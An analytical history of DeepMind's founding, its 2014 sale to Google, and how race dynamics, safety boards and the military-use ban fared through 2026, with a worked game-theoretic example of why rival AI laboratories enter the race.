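The model makes a single laboratory look too safe, though, because it assumes that a team taking every precaution runs no risk. In 2009 Legg expected that nobody would know how to make AGI safe by the early 2020s, in which case even a patient laboratory could fail. The model also takes the number of teams as given. The one-laboratory plan works only if that number stays at one, so anyone defending the plan has to explain why nobody else would start.

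### Why a second laboratory starts anyway

Suppose one careful laboratory is working on AGI alone, with a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a group of outsiders is thinking of starting a second. The second laboratory would have a 30 per cent chance of winning, but the race would raise the chance of catastrophe to 20 per cent, whoever won. Each side values its own safe success at 1, the other's safe success at 0.4 and a catastrophe at 0. The 0.4 measures how far each side trusts the other to use AGI well, and corresponds to an enmity of 0.6 in the race model.

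If the outsiders stay out, they have a 90 per cent chance of an outcome they value at 0.4:

0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36

If they enter, the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to 80 per cent, but they might win:

0.8 × (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.464

The outsiders therefore enter, knowing that they double the chance of catastrophe, and by their own values this is the right decision. The first laboratory's expected value falls from 0.9 to 0.656, while the expected value for an observer who does not mind which laboratory succeeds falls from 0.9 to 0.8. Both want the outsiders to stay out, but neither can stop them from entering.

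The outsiders stay out if they trust the first laboratory enough. Raising the trust value from 0.4 to 0.7 makes the two options almost equal, at 0.632 for entering and 0.63 for staying out. Staying out becomes the better option at about 0.71, and at a trust value of 0.8 it gives the outsiders 0.72, compared with 0.688 for entering.

Fear of catastrophe is a much weaker deterrent. With the trust value back at 0.4, the outsiders would still enter if the race raised the chance of catastrophe to 37 per cent, almost four times what it was. A lead deters them better, but only if it is very long. Outsiders who expect a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe after entering will still enter if they have more than about an 8 per cent chance of winning.

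The one-laboratory plan therefore works only if every group with the money and talent to compete either trusts the leader a great deal or has almost no hope of catching up. If there are five such groups, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of trusting the leader enough to stay out, the chance that all five do so is about a third. The group that enters will tend to be the one that trusts the leader least, which makes the race more hostile.

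The founders' argument makes this problem worse because it could apply to any laboratory, not only DeepMind. Anyone who believes that AGI is coming, that the first builder will shape the outcome and that careful people should lead, and who thinks they are more careful than the people already at work, can conclude that they should start a laboratory. Most people think well of their own judgement. Mallaby said at the Council on Foreign Relations that every early AI laboratory began with people saying they must not destroy humanity. We would need evidence to say what moved OpenAI's founders in particular, but they did not need to reject DeepMind's reasoning to compete with it.

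Warning people about superintelligence has a similar drawback. When Hassabis told Musk that dangerous machines could follow people to Mars, he gave Musk a reason to care both about AI and about who controlled it. Such a warning won't keep a powerful listener out of the race unless he trusts the person who gave it.

### A referee in place of a single laboratory

Hassabis no longer proposes that one team should build AGI alone. At Stanford he said the leading laboratories are in a prisoners' dilemma, in which each party gains by breaking an agreement that would make them all better off. A laboratory that spends longer making a model safe falls behind one that releases its model sooner. He added that the companies are racing within a larger race between the United States and China.

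In July 2026, Hassabis proposed an American standards body to test the most advanced models in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under federal oversight. Laboratories would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories. Hassabis hoped that it would lead to shared international standards.

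In private, Hassabis was more ambitious about the proposed standards body's international role. He compared the body with the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations-linked organization that promotes nuclear safeguards, according to Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI’s top table* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026) reported that he had discussed the idea with the White House, European officials and competing laboratories, and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year.

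This body would be a joint referee for several companies that each went on building AGI, rather than a joint laboratory. It would try to stop them from gaining an advantage by cutting precautions, but it would not discourage new laboratories. In the invented example, a perfect referee would keep the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent however many laboratories there were. The outsiders would then get 0.522 by entering, so they would be keener to enter than before, but the observer would have no reason to mind. A real referee would be less effective, and it would depend on the companies it was checking for most of its money.

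Rivals seem more willing to accept a referee than they were to accept a single laboratory. Altman called Hassabis's plan "a thoughtful proposal", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Future is not yet written’*, and has suggested an American-led forum to certify countries and companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported critics' fears that such rules would protect the biggest companies, which already have the lawyers and security teams to pass a complicated certification. Hassabis's plan partly addresses this concern by exempting models below the frontier, but a start-up would lose the exemption as soon as it began to catch up.

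The proposal shows that his original plan lacked a way for outsiders to check that the people in charge were as careful as they claimed. It does not show that he could have made the same proposal in 2010, when few officials would have listened to a plan for regulating machines that most investors thought impossible.

### If AGI was coming anyway

The founders' best defence is that staying out would have left AGI to less careful people. Mallaby made a similar point about Hassabis's position today, saying it "wouldn't improve matters" if Hassabis gave up AI for a professorship in theoretical physics, so staying in AI may be a legitimate choice.

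That is a strong argument for staying in 2026, when several companies would carry on without him, but a weaker one for starting in 2010, when hardly anyone else was trying to build AGI. It also supports DeepMind's competitors at least as much as DeepMind. While DeepMind's founders had only a forecast to point to, the founders of a second laboratory could point to a real company, with staff and results, that was going to build AGI whatever they did.

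Anyone defending the decision to start a careful laboratory has to show that the alternative was worse. In the invented example, a careful laboratory that attracts a rival leaves the world with a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. Starting it was still a good decision if the alternative was a careless company working alone, with a 30 per cent chance, but a bad one if the alternative was a 10 per cent chance, or another decade in which nobody made a serious attempt and safety researchers had time to work.

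Evidence that less careful people were already putting serious money into AGI, for reasons unrelated to DeepMind, would strengthen the defence. Evidence that the other projects began as responses to DeepMind would defeat it, because the founders cannot excuse themselves by pointing to competitors they created. If AGI was certain to come but would have come ten years later without DeepMind, the founders gave up the ten years that Hassabis now says he would have liked to spend on making it safely.

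The defence also holds only if the careful laboratory stays careful and either wins or makes its rivals more careful. Mallaby pointed out at the same event that if one or two laboratories are safe and eight are not, the world is no safer. DeepMind's record is mixed. It had systems equivalent to ChatGPT when OpenAI released it in 2022, according to Financial Express, but had not put them on the market. That may have been caution, though Google also had commercial reasons to wait because its search engine was profitable. Hassabis told Mallaby soon after the release, "this is war". Google merged its two AI laboratories and began to hurry. Mallaby concluded that the incentives for releasing AI gradually had crumbled, as the race model predicts for a leader whose caution depends on the size of its lead.

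## Why DeepMind sold itself to Google, and how Facebook answered

Hassabis had told his employees that DeepMind would always be independent, but by the autumn of 2013, three years after founding the company, he was in talks to sell it. Mallaby gives the fullest account of the sale. Older accounts agree that Facebook offered more money and that Google won anyway. The accounts differ on when the bidding began, how serious Musk's rival bid was, and how much Google paid.

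Musk seems to have helped start the bidding without meaning to. Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, wrote that Musk invested $5 million in DeepMind soon after meeting Hassabis in 2012, and described the company to Page within weeks of talking with Hassabis about the dangers of AI. This timing fits the report by Metz and colleagues that Google and Facebook were both pursuing DeepMind by the end of that year. Still, Musk probably only hastened bidding that would have happened anyway. DeepMind and Google had both bid for Hinton's team in 2012, and so few companies were working seriously on neural networks that Google's researchers would soon have noticed DeepMind without him.

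In Mallaby's account, Page began personally courting DeepMind in June 2013, when he and Hassabis went for a walk. Page was an unusually willing buyer. His father had studied neural networks in the 1960s, and early in his career Page said he had built Google solely to found an AI company, according to Hodson. Hassabis told Fortune's editor in *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026) that, as he recalled, Page himself drove the purchase. He recalled telling Page that DeepMind might become Google's most important acquisition, although Google had already bought YouTube and Android.

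The talks with Google continued into the autumn, and Facebook also made an offer. Metz and colleagues reported that it would have paid the founders more, but that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, would not accept their two conditions, a ban on military use and an independent board to oversee AGI. Mallaby adds that Hassabis tested Zuckerberg by talking to him about other new technologies as well as AI. Hassabis turned him down after finding that Zuckerberg did not see AI as more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. He seems to have read Zuckerberg correctly. In March 2014, two months after losing DeepMind, Facebook agreed to pay about $2 billion for Oculus, a maker of virtual-reality headsets.

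The founders turned down the larger payout, which is good evidence that they were not selling mainly to get rich. The test also shows that Hassabis wanted the buyer who was more excited about AI. Such a buyer was likely to support the research for longer, but also to push it harder. Page was not especially worried about the danger of AI either. According to Isaacson, he was dismissive when Musk raised it in their late-night conversations.

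Before the deal closed, Google sent Jeff Dean, one of its most senior engineers, to inspect DeepMind's code. DeepMind had no product on sale, so Google could not judge it by revenue. Dean could judge whether the engineering was good, though not whether the approach would lead to AGI. On 26 January 2014 The Information reported that Google had beaten Facebook to the company.

### Musk's attempt to take the company over

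Musk heard at the end of 2013 that Google was about to buy DeepMind, and he tried to prevent it. According to Mallaby, he wanted Tesla or SpaceX to take DeepMind over. Isaacson names neither company, but describes Musk trying to arrange financing with Luke Nosek, the Founders Fund partner who had championed the first investment. During a party in Los Angeles, the two men shut themselves in an upstairs closet and talked to Hassabis over Skype for an hour. Musk argued that Page was the wrong person to control the future of AI.

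According to Business Insider, Musk's last-minute attempt to buy DeepMind never reached its board. *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, Knowles's (2026) review of Mallaby's book, overstates his effort by describing a bidding war between Musk, Zuckerberg and Google's founders. It is also unclear how Musk would have funded a purchase. Tesla had never had a profitable year, and Thiel had stopped investing in DeepMind a year earlier. A takeover by Tesla would have given the technology to a listed company dominated by one man, which is close to what Musk disliked about Google.

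The call matters more as a warning than as a bid. Before the sale closed, Musk, one of DeepMind's own investors, had told Hassabis that Page should not control AI and had tried to raise money to stop the sale. Hassabis could not have known that Musk would help found a competitor less than two years later. But he knew that the sale alarmed Musk, who was very rich and took the dangers of AI seriously, partly because Hassabis had explained them to him.

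Musk and Tallinn also stopped being shareholders when Google bought the whole company. Their stakes were too small to block the sale, and they lost whatever insight into DeepMind's work their shares had given them.

### What Google paid

The two sides negotiated DeepMind's price by headcount. According to Mallaby, the first valuation was about $10 million for each of the company's 30 to 40 people, or $300 million to $400 million in total. The counter-proposal was roughly double that, or $600 million to $800 million.

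Reports of the final price range from $400 million to $650 million. The Information reported at the time that Google was paying more than $500 million. Hodson later gave $600 million, while Metz and colleagues and Knowles both gave $650 million. The $650 million figure is probably the best, because the writers who gave it had the most access to the people involved and it falls within the range of the counter-proposal.

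The lowest figure may come from confusing pounds with dollars. British newspapers reported a price of £400 million, which was about $660 million at the time, so the highest and lowest figures could be the same price. The lowest figure may also come from earlier in the negotiations, since $400 million was the top of the first valuation. The founders also received part of their money later, on condition that they stayed, and people could reasonably disagree about whether to count those payments in the price.

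Hassabis made $136 million from the sale, according to Knowles, which is about a fifth of $650 million. Hodson had earlier estimated that his stock was probably worth around £100 million, a similar amount. Knowles gives no figures for Legg or Suleyman. A source close to the company told Hodson that Alphabet had made the founders wait two more years before they could leave with their full payment. The money therefore gave them a personal reason to stay at Google, whatever they thought of it as an owner.

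### Why the founders sold

Hassabis says his main reason for selling was computing power. A laboratory with more computers can train larger neural networks and test more ideas. He told Fortune that he knew he was "sort of underselling" the company, but that the mission mattered more to him than the money and that Google's computers would speed it up.

Hodson listed access to computing power among the benefits of the sale in 2019, before ChatGPT, so Hassabis did not invent this reason with the hindsight of 2026, when everyone in AI knew that computing power was decisive. The reason is plausible, but it does not help him much against the charge of starting a race, because he is saying that he sold DeepMind to reach AGI sooner. He now wishes that AGI could have taken ten years longer.

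According to *Book Review*, he also hated raising money and realised that he would have to sell. Fundraising took up about half his time now that Thiel had stopped investing and London's investors were of little use for a project like his. The burden of fundraising is an understandable but weak reason to hand over a technology he considered dangerous. He could have hired someone else to raise money, though investors in a company with no product usually want to meet the founder.

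The fear of losing staff was more serious. Metz and colleagues reported that the auction for Hinton's team convinced Hassabis he had no choice but to sell, because it showed how much large companies would pay for AI researchers. Researchers were DeepMind's greatest asset, and an independent DeepMind could have lost its best ones one at a time even if it had enough money to keep operating.

The founders had some choice, though, so "no choice" goes too far. Hodson wrote that Hassabis did not need to sell, because DeepMind had plenty of cash and he had sketched a plan to pay for research by designing games. The founders therefore cannot claim under the control condition that they were forced to sell. They had time to look for other arrangements, though perhaps not much.

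Still, the games plan was a weak alternative. Hassabis had helped to create *Theme Park*, which sold 15 million copies, but several games from his own studio, Elixir, did poorly, and he closed it in 2005. Even a very successful game would probably not have paid for the laboratory that DeepMind became, which lost £282 million in 2017, about 140 times what it had raised in its first round. An independent DeepMind would have needed less, because it would have grown more slowly and spent less. But the loss suggests that games could have supported only a much smaller laboratory, which Google and Facebook could easily have outbid for staff.

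### Comparing the four options

The founders could stay independent, go with Musk, or sell to Facebook or Google. The table compares these options as they looked in late 2013. The last column is partly guesswork, because it concerns what other people would have done.

| Option | Money | Computing power | Control over use | Likely effect on rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay independent | Enough for the time being, then more investors or income from games | Whatever DeepMind could afford to buy or rent | The founders, within limits set by their investors | Google and Facebook keep hiring, and try to take DeepMind's staff |
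| Musk | Uncertain, because he had not secured the financing | Probably far less than Google or Facebook had | Mostly Musk | Google and Facebook still compete, but Musk has little reason to start another laboratory |
| Facebook | The biggest payout for the founders | Plentiful | Facebook, which refused both conditions | Google keeps its own AI group, and Musk may still object |
| Google | About $650 million | Plentiful, and probably the most of any bidder | Google, which accepted both conditions | Facebook builds its own laboratory, and Musk is shut out |

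Google looks like the best choice if the founders cared most about computing power and promises about how their technology would be used. Facebook offered similar resources without the promises. Musk shared their worries about safety, but he might not have been able to pay for the research, and he would have had at least as much power over the company as Page. If DeepMind had stayed independent, the founders would have kept control for as long as they could keep their staff.

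The choice of Google looks worse if the aim was to avoid a race. Google already had Google Brain and Hinton's team, so buying DeepMind put a large share of the world's best neural-network researchers under one owner. A sale to Facebook would have divided those researchers more evenly between the two companies. That might have made them compete harder, but it would have given outsiders less reason to fear that one company would control AGI.

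Google ran DeepMind and Google Brain as separate groups for nine years after the sale. Owning both gave outsiders reason to fear a monopoly without giving DeepMind's founders the single laboratory they had wanted. This weakens the defence, which a supporter of the one-laboratory plan could make, that the aim was to gather the best researchers under one owner.

DeepMind would have had competitors under any of the four options. Google and Facebook both wanted AI researchers before anyone agreed to sell, and both would have kept looking if DeepMind had been unavailable. The founders could influence who their rivals would be and how much those rivals distrusted them. Musk's offer was probably the best of the four in those respects, but it was also the least likely to work.

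### Whether independence was impossible

OpenAI and Anthropic seem to prove that an independent AGI company could raise enough money. OpenAI urgently needed new funds after Musk left in 2018, and Microsoft invested $1 billion the following year, more than Google had paid for DeepMind. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and two years later it accepted investments of $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google, Metz and colleagues reported.

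However, both companies got this money from technology giants like the one DeepMind's critics blame it for joining. Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its own products, including its Bing search engine. The later fundraising therefore shows that an AGI company could avoid being wholly owned by a technology giant, but it doesn't show that such a company could do without a giant's backing.

DeepMind could also have offered Google or Facebook a minority stake in return for money and computers, much as OpenAI later did with Microsoft. Accounts of the events of 2013 describe offers for the whole company, and it is uncertain whether Page would have accepted less. But anyone arguing that the founders had no alternative to a full sale needs to show that this option was unavailable too.

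Hindsight makes the comparison unfair. By 2019, investors had seen AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat one of the world's best players. They also knew that DeepMind's early backers had made about fifty times their money. In 2013, DeepMind could show investors a program that played some Atari games, and Thiel, its most committed backer, had already decided that AI was too expensive. DeepMind's success, much of it paid for by Google, made it easier for later companies to raise money.

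Another reason OpenAI's early history is a poor test is that its first funding was partly a response to the sale. Musk was one of OpenAI's founding backers, and his anger at losing DeepMind was among his motives. If DeepMind had turned Google down, he might have given it some of the money he later gave OpenAI, or he might have remained a small investor because nothing had alarmed him.

Hassabis and Suleyman later persuaded Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, to pledge $1 billion towards separating DeepMind from Google, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026). If DeepMind had been able to stay independent for a few more years, it might have raised such money without having to persuade an owner to let it go. But its founders did not know in 2013 that investors would become so generous, and their researchers might have left in the meantime.

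Independence would not necessarily have made DeepMind slower or more careful. Google's cash let DeepMind's scientists do long-term research without worrying much about revenue. Axios reported that OpenAI, by contrast, was testing advertisements in early 2026 and expected to lose $14 billion that year. A company that is losing money has to impress investors and sell products, which gives it reasons to hurry. On this evidence, staying independent in 2013 would have been difficult and risky, but the founders could have tried for longer.

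### How Facebook got its laboratory

After Facebook's bid for DeepMind failed, Zuckerberg set up his own AI laboratory, which Facebook announced in December 2013. To lead it, he hired Yann LeCun, a New York University professor whose work on neural networks that recognise images went back to the 1980s. Facebook also tried to hire LeCun's former doctoral student Koray Kavukcuoglu from DeepMind, but he stayed and now runs Google DeepMind.

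Facebook announced its laboratory a month before Google confirmed that it was buying DeepMind, so it was not responding to public news of the sale. Any effect the sale process had came through the bidding. Zuckerberg had spent months considering how much a team of AI researchers was worth to him, and then DeepMind's founders turned him down. He still had the money and a reason to want such a team, and he now knew that Google was trying to buy DeepMind. Facebook's laboratory was therefore the first competitor that the sale helped to produce.

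But the sale probably affected when Facebook opened its laboratory more than whether it opened one. Facebook was already pursuing DeepMind at the end of 2012, before DeepMind rejected it, and had set up its own small neural-network group by September 2013. Zuckerberg's interest more likely came from the image-recognition program that Hinton and his students built in 2012, which also attracted Google, Microsoft and the Chinese internet company Baidu. Metz and colleagues do not name Facebook among the bidders for Hinton's team, so Zuckerberg may have entered the contest a little late and been in more of a hurry as a result.

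Ten days after the purchase became public, Fortune's *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race* (2014) described "a new arms race in the Internet industry" and noted that Amazon, Microsoft and Facebook also had big AI projects. Jan Dawson, an analyst, told the magazine that the purchase was about "staying ahead of the competition", and that nobody would be able to point to a particular product it had made possible. The article is useful evidence because it was written before OpenAI existed, so its description of a race was not shaped by hindsight about the later one. But it treats the purchase as one move in a contest already under way.

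If Zuckerberg had never bid for DeepMind, he would probably have hired LeCun or someone like him within a year or two. If his bid had succeeded, DeepMind would have been Facebook's AI laboratory. Either way, Google would have had a well-funded competitor. The sale process may have brought that competitor forward by some months, and so helped in a small way to start the race.

It is also doubtful that Facebook's laboratory was racing towards AGI at first. Zuckerberg did not think AI was more important than other new technologies, which was why Hassabis had rejected him. Zuckerberg therefore had little reason to cut precautions for fear that Google would reach AGI before him. In 2013 his laboratory competed with DeepMind mainly for researchers and useful discoveries, and he made very large bets on AI only later.

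### What happened to researchers' pay

Competition for AI researchers had begun to push up their price before DeepMind was sold. In 2012 Baidu offered Hinton and his two students $12 million to join it. "We did not know how much we were worth," Hinton told Metz and colleagues, and he decided to hold an auction. Microsoft dropped out after the price passed $30 million, came back at $37 million and dropped out again. Baidu and Google were still raising their bids when Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million, because he and his students wanted to work for Google.

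That came to nearly $15 million for each of the three. Google paid $650 million for DeepMind, or between $16 million and $22 million for each of its 30 to 40 people. This was more per person than the price of Hinton's team, though the first valuation, at $10 million each, would have been less.

These figures are prices for companies, not salaries. The money for Hinton's company went to him and his students, but much of the money for DeepMind went to its founders and investors, so an ordinary DeepMind researcher got far less than $16 million. DeepMind's later accounts are a better guide to pay. According to Hodson, the company spent £200 million on staff in 2017, but that total reflects hundreds of new employees as well as higher pay, so it doesn't show how much any one person's salary rose.

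By August 2025 the offers to individuals were much larger. Fortune reported that Dario Amodei said his employees at Anthropic were turning down a $100 million payout from Zuckerberg, which for one person is a quarter of the lowest reported price for all of DeepMind. ChatGPT's success explains much more of that rise than Google's purchase of DeepMind eleven years earlier does, because it showed that AI products could bring in enormous sums.

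The sale's effect on pay is hard to separate from that of Hinton's earlier auction, which had already shown large companies what a few leading researchers could cost. DeepMind's price showed that a start-up with no product could also be worth hundreds of millions of dollars if it employed enough of the right people. This gave researchers a reason to start companies or join them early, and investors a reason to fund them. It also made the one-laboratory plan less realistic, since anyone who wanted to gather the best researchers in one place now had to outbid several of the richest companies in the world.

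## The safety conditions of the sale, and why they did not hold

Google accepted the two conditions that Zuckerberg had refused. It agreed to set up a safety board that would include people from outside the company, and not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. Mallaby adds that the ban covered surveillance, which fits Hassabis's statement that "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes", as Turner reports it in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. Turner was a research scientist at Google DeepMind until June 2026 and left because he thought the company had broken this promise.

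The conditions seem to have helped Google beat Facebook's higher bid. According to The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*, Tallinn said DeepMind chose Google partly for the promise of a neutral board, though he had not seen the details of the negotiations.

Don Harrison negotiated the deal for Google, which gave up little by accepting the conditions. AGI did not exist, so a board with power over it took nothing away from Google in 2014, and DeepMind had no military business to give up. If Google had refused, it would have lost its main advantage over a higher bidder. This does not show that Google agreed in bad faith, but its agreement was weak evidence of how it would behave once keeping the promise required a sacrifice.

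### The terms, and what remains secret

The public learned about the ethics board from a leak to The Information. Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* noted at the time that it was unclear how the board would work, who would sit on it or when anyone would consult it.

Five years later, Hodson reported that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drafted by senior London barristers, in the year before the purchase. A person familiar with the deal said that it gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that technology might exist, and that this was a solid legal protection, not a cosmetic concession. Another source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer his detailed questions.

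If this description is right, the founders had won a remarkable term, because Google would own the company without controlling its most valuable product. But the panel's control would begin only once somebody decided that a system counted as AGI. Developers still disagree about what AGI is, and Google would have a strong commercial reason to set the threshold high. With power only over finished AGI, the panel would also have no say in how quickly the company tried to build it. Tallinn described a broader board that would oversee DeepMind's operations in general, so even people close to the company described the board's powers differently.

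Google and DeepMind have never published the text of the conditions, the board's membership, its voting rules or its minutes. They also haven't published a definition of AGI for the board to use, or a penalty for breaking either promise. Outside reporting does little to fill these gaps, as the table shows.

| Question | Safety board | Ban on military use |
|---|---|---|
| Who appointed the people in charge? | Unpublished, though one source told Hodson that the founders had seats | Unpublished, and Google may have been the only judge of what counted as military |
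| Who had a veto? | The board, over AGI, according to Hodson's source | Nobody outside Google, on the public evidence |
| Who could enforce it? | DeepMind, which Google owned after the sale, and perhaps the founders | DeepMind, which Google owned after the sale, and perhaps the founders |
| What happened on breach? | No published penalty | No published penalty |

Enforcement looks like the weakest part of the safety conditions. Before the sale, either company could have sued the other for breaking a contract. Afterwards, Google owned DeepMind, and an owner can usually replace a subsidiary's directors. The new directors can agree to change a contract or decline to sue over it, unless the contract gives someone else a right to object. The founders may have had such a right, but if so, they have never used it in public.

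### The meeting at SpaceX

The safety board's only known meeting took place at SpaceX in August 2015, about a year and a half after the sale. Musk, a board member, hosted it. Other attendees included Page, Hassabis, Hoffman and Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, according to R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026). Metz and colleagues also reported that Brin, Suleyman and Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, attended.

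DeepMind's founders used the meeting to tell the board about their progress and the risks they saw. Metz and colleagues reported that Suleyman gave a presentation titled "The Pitchforkers Are Coming". He warned that AI could spread disinformation and that people who lost their jobs to it would blame Google. He thought Google would have to share its wealth with them. Musk agreed. Schmidt thought the worries were overblown, and Page said AI would create more jobs than it destroyed.

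None of these accounts describes a vote or a proposal to vote on. DeepMind's best programs played games in 2015, so there was no dangerous system to approve or stop. The members also disagreed about whether there was much of a problem. Musk has since said that Page "did not care about safety" (Fortune, 2023). A board can overcome such disagreement if it has an agreed way to make decisions, but nobody has shown that this one did. The Google executives who attended also ran the company that the board was supposed to restrain.

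Musk concluded that the board was "basically bullshit", according to R&D World. He was hardly neutral, even if the claim that he used the meeting to plan OpenAI is false, since he and Hoffman were both backing it by December. Still, no one has reported a second meeting, which supports his opinion of the board more than it supports DeepMind's later statements.

### Years without names

At a press conference in January 2016, five months after the SpaceX meeting, Hassabis gave a much more favourable account of the board, telling The Guardian that it was "progressing very well". He said it was an internal board, meant for the time being to educate its members, and had done nothing important enough to announce. The Guardian asked DeepMind and Google for details several times in the three years after the sale, and this was the only answer it received on the record.

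When the newspaper asked whether DeepMind still stood by that answer, a spokesperson said it was crucial to bring in independent experts from outside AI, and that teaching them about the technology would take a lot of time. That is a reasonable way to prepare a board, but three years after Google had promised oversight, DeepMind was still talking about educating its members and would not say who they were.

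Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who co-wrote the race model, defended the secrecy. He said the board was meant to deal with long-term questions, so getting it right mattered more than doing it quickly. Members may also speak more frankly about confidential research in private. But because of the secrecy, outsiders could not tell whether the board was careful or had never met. The secrecy also hurt the founders, because employees and journalists could not help defend terms they had not seen.

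DeepMind's experience with health care suggests that openness would not have been enough either. In 2016 it set up a separate panel to review its work with British hospitals. It published the members' names, and they were unpaid and free to criticise the company in public. Hodson reported that one of them, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017 because he thought the panel was more for show than for oversight. According to several people, Suleyman had scoffed when Bracken asked for powers like those of a company's non-executive directors. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this. Julian Huppert, who led the panel, argued that its members' freedom to speak made it a more radical form of governance than Bracken had expected.

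In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb the health team, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals only three days' notice. Two years earlier, Suleyman had written that patient data would never be linked with Google's products. DeepMind said that contracts would move only with the hospitals' consent, and that the move would not allow other Google products to use the data. The panel had no power to prevent a change of owner, though it could object publicly.

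### Project Mario

DeepMind's founders also tried to replace the board with something stronger. In an effort code-named Project Mario, which Mallaby describes in his biography, they negotiated for a spin-out that would have partially separated DeepMind from Google. A new board would have had three seats each for DeepMind, Alphabet and independent members.

A nine-seat board that decides by simple majority needs five votes, so neither DeepMind nor Alphabet could have outvoted the other without at least two of the independent members. That would have been a much stronger check than a panel with unknown powers, provided Alphabet did not choose the independent members. The board would also have covered decisions made long before anyone reached AGI.

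By 2016 the two sides had a term sheet, a list of a deal's main points drawn up before lawyers write the full contract. Most of the terms in such a document are usually not binding. Sundar Pichai, who had become Google's chief executive in 2015, objected to the plan. He was telling investors that computing was about to become "AI first", so he had a reason to keep Google's best-known AI laboratory inside the company.

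The founders then planned to raise $5 billion from outside, and Hoffman promised $1 billion of it. At the rate DeepMind was losing money in 2017, $5 billion would have lasted more than a decade, though a growing laboratory would have spent it much faster. But Alphabet owned the company and did not have to sell it, whatever the founders offered. If Alphabet refused, the founders could leave and try to take their researchers with them, but they would have had to start again without the code they had written at DeepMind.

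The negotiations produced another term sheet in 2018, with $15 billion over ten years, or $1.5 billion a year. That was about four times what DeepMind lost in 2017, so lack of money was no longer the main obstacle to a separate DeepMind. This deal collapsed too, and Google took over the health team the same year.

The founders also lost their most important ally when Page handed over the running of Alphabet to Pichai in December 2019. Page had made the original promises, and Hodson described him as a sympathiser at the highest level of Alphabet. Pichai had objected to the 2016 plan.

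Hassabis told employees on a video call in April 2021 that DeepMind's talks with Google about gaining more autonomy were over, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). The founders had proposed, among other ideas, a legal structure like those used by non-profit groups, because they did not think a single company should control such powerful technology. The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* reported that Google refused because it had already invested so much money in DeepMind.

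Google's objection was reasonable from its shareholders' point of view. It also meant the founders' bargaining position got worse each year, because every payment that kept DeepMind running gave Google another reason to keep it. Hassabis told the staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review their work, whereas Alphabet would have had only a third of the seats on the proposed board of nine.

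### What became of the ban on military use

Google's first big dispute over military AI concerned a different part of the company. In 2018, more than 4,600 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to identify objects in drone footage, and at least 13 resigned, according to Thubron's *Google isn't backing away from Pentagon AI work, it's doubling down*. Google did not renew the contract.

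Google also published a set of AI principles in 2018. They ruled out weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms. The principles covered all of Google, but they banned less than the 2014 promise about DeepMind, because an army can use AI for planning, supplies and much else without building it into a weapon. They were also company policy, which Google could rewrite whenever it liked, whereas the 2014 ban was supposed to be a condition of the sale. In a separate pledge in 2018, Hassabis and Jeff Dean promised not to support lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person deciding.

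On 4 February 2025, Hassabis and a colleague announced new principles without the bans on weapons and surveillance. They wrote that countries and companies were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. This made competition an official reason for dropping a safeguard, which is part of what makes a race dangerous. Hassabis later said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles", which, as Turner pointed out, contradicts the announcement. Hassabis may have meant that Google still weighed benefits against harms, but it had dropped two specific promises.

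By January 2026 Google was openly seeking more national security work. Thubron reported that Hassabis told DeepMind's staff at a meeting that he was comfortable with this and that it made sense to help elected governments with cybersecurity and biosecurity. Both examples are defensive, but the Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow every lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the government labelled it a "supply chain risk", an instruction to the armed forces and their contractors to stop using its products.

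In late April 2026, Google signed a contract for classified work that allows the Pentagon to use its models for "any lawful government purpose", according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. The contract states that the system is "not intended for, and should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* quoted Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, who said that "should not" does not create an enforceable duty, as "shall not" would. Google also gave up any right to veto lawful government decisions and agreed to adjust its safety filters when the government asks. OpenAI says it kept full control of its safety software in a similar deal two months earlier.

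More than 600 employees, many of them at DeepMind, had asked Pichai to reject all classified work. About twenty of those who signed openly were directors or vice presidents, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. One DeepMind researcher told Transformer that managers had repeatedly said Google would not give in to the Pentagon. Employees then learned of the contract from news stories.

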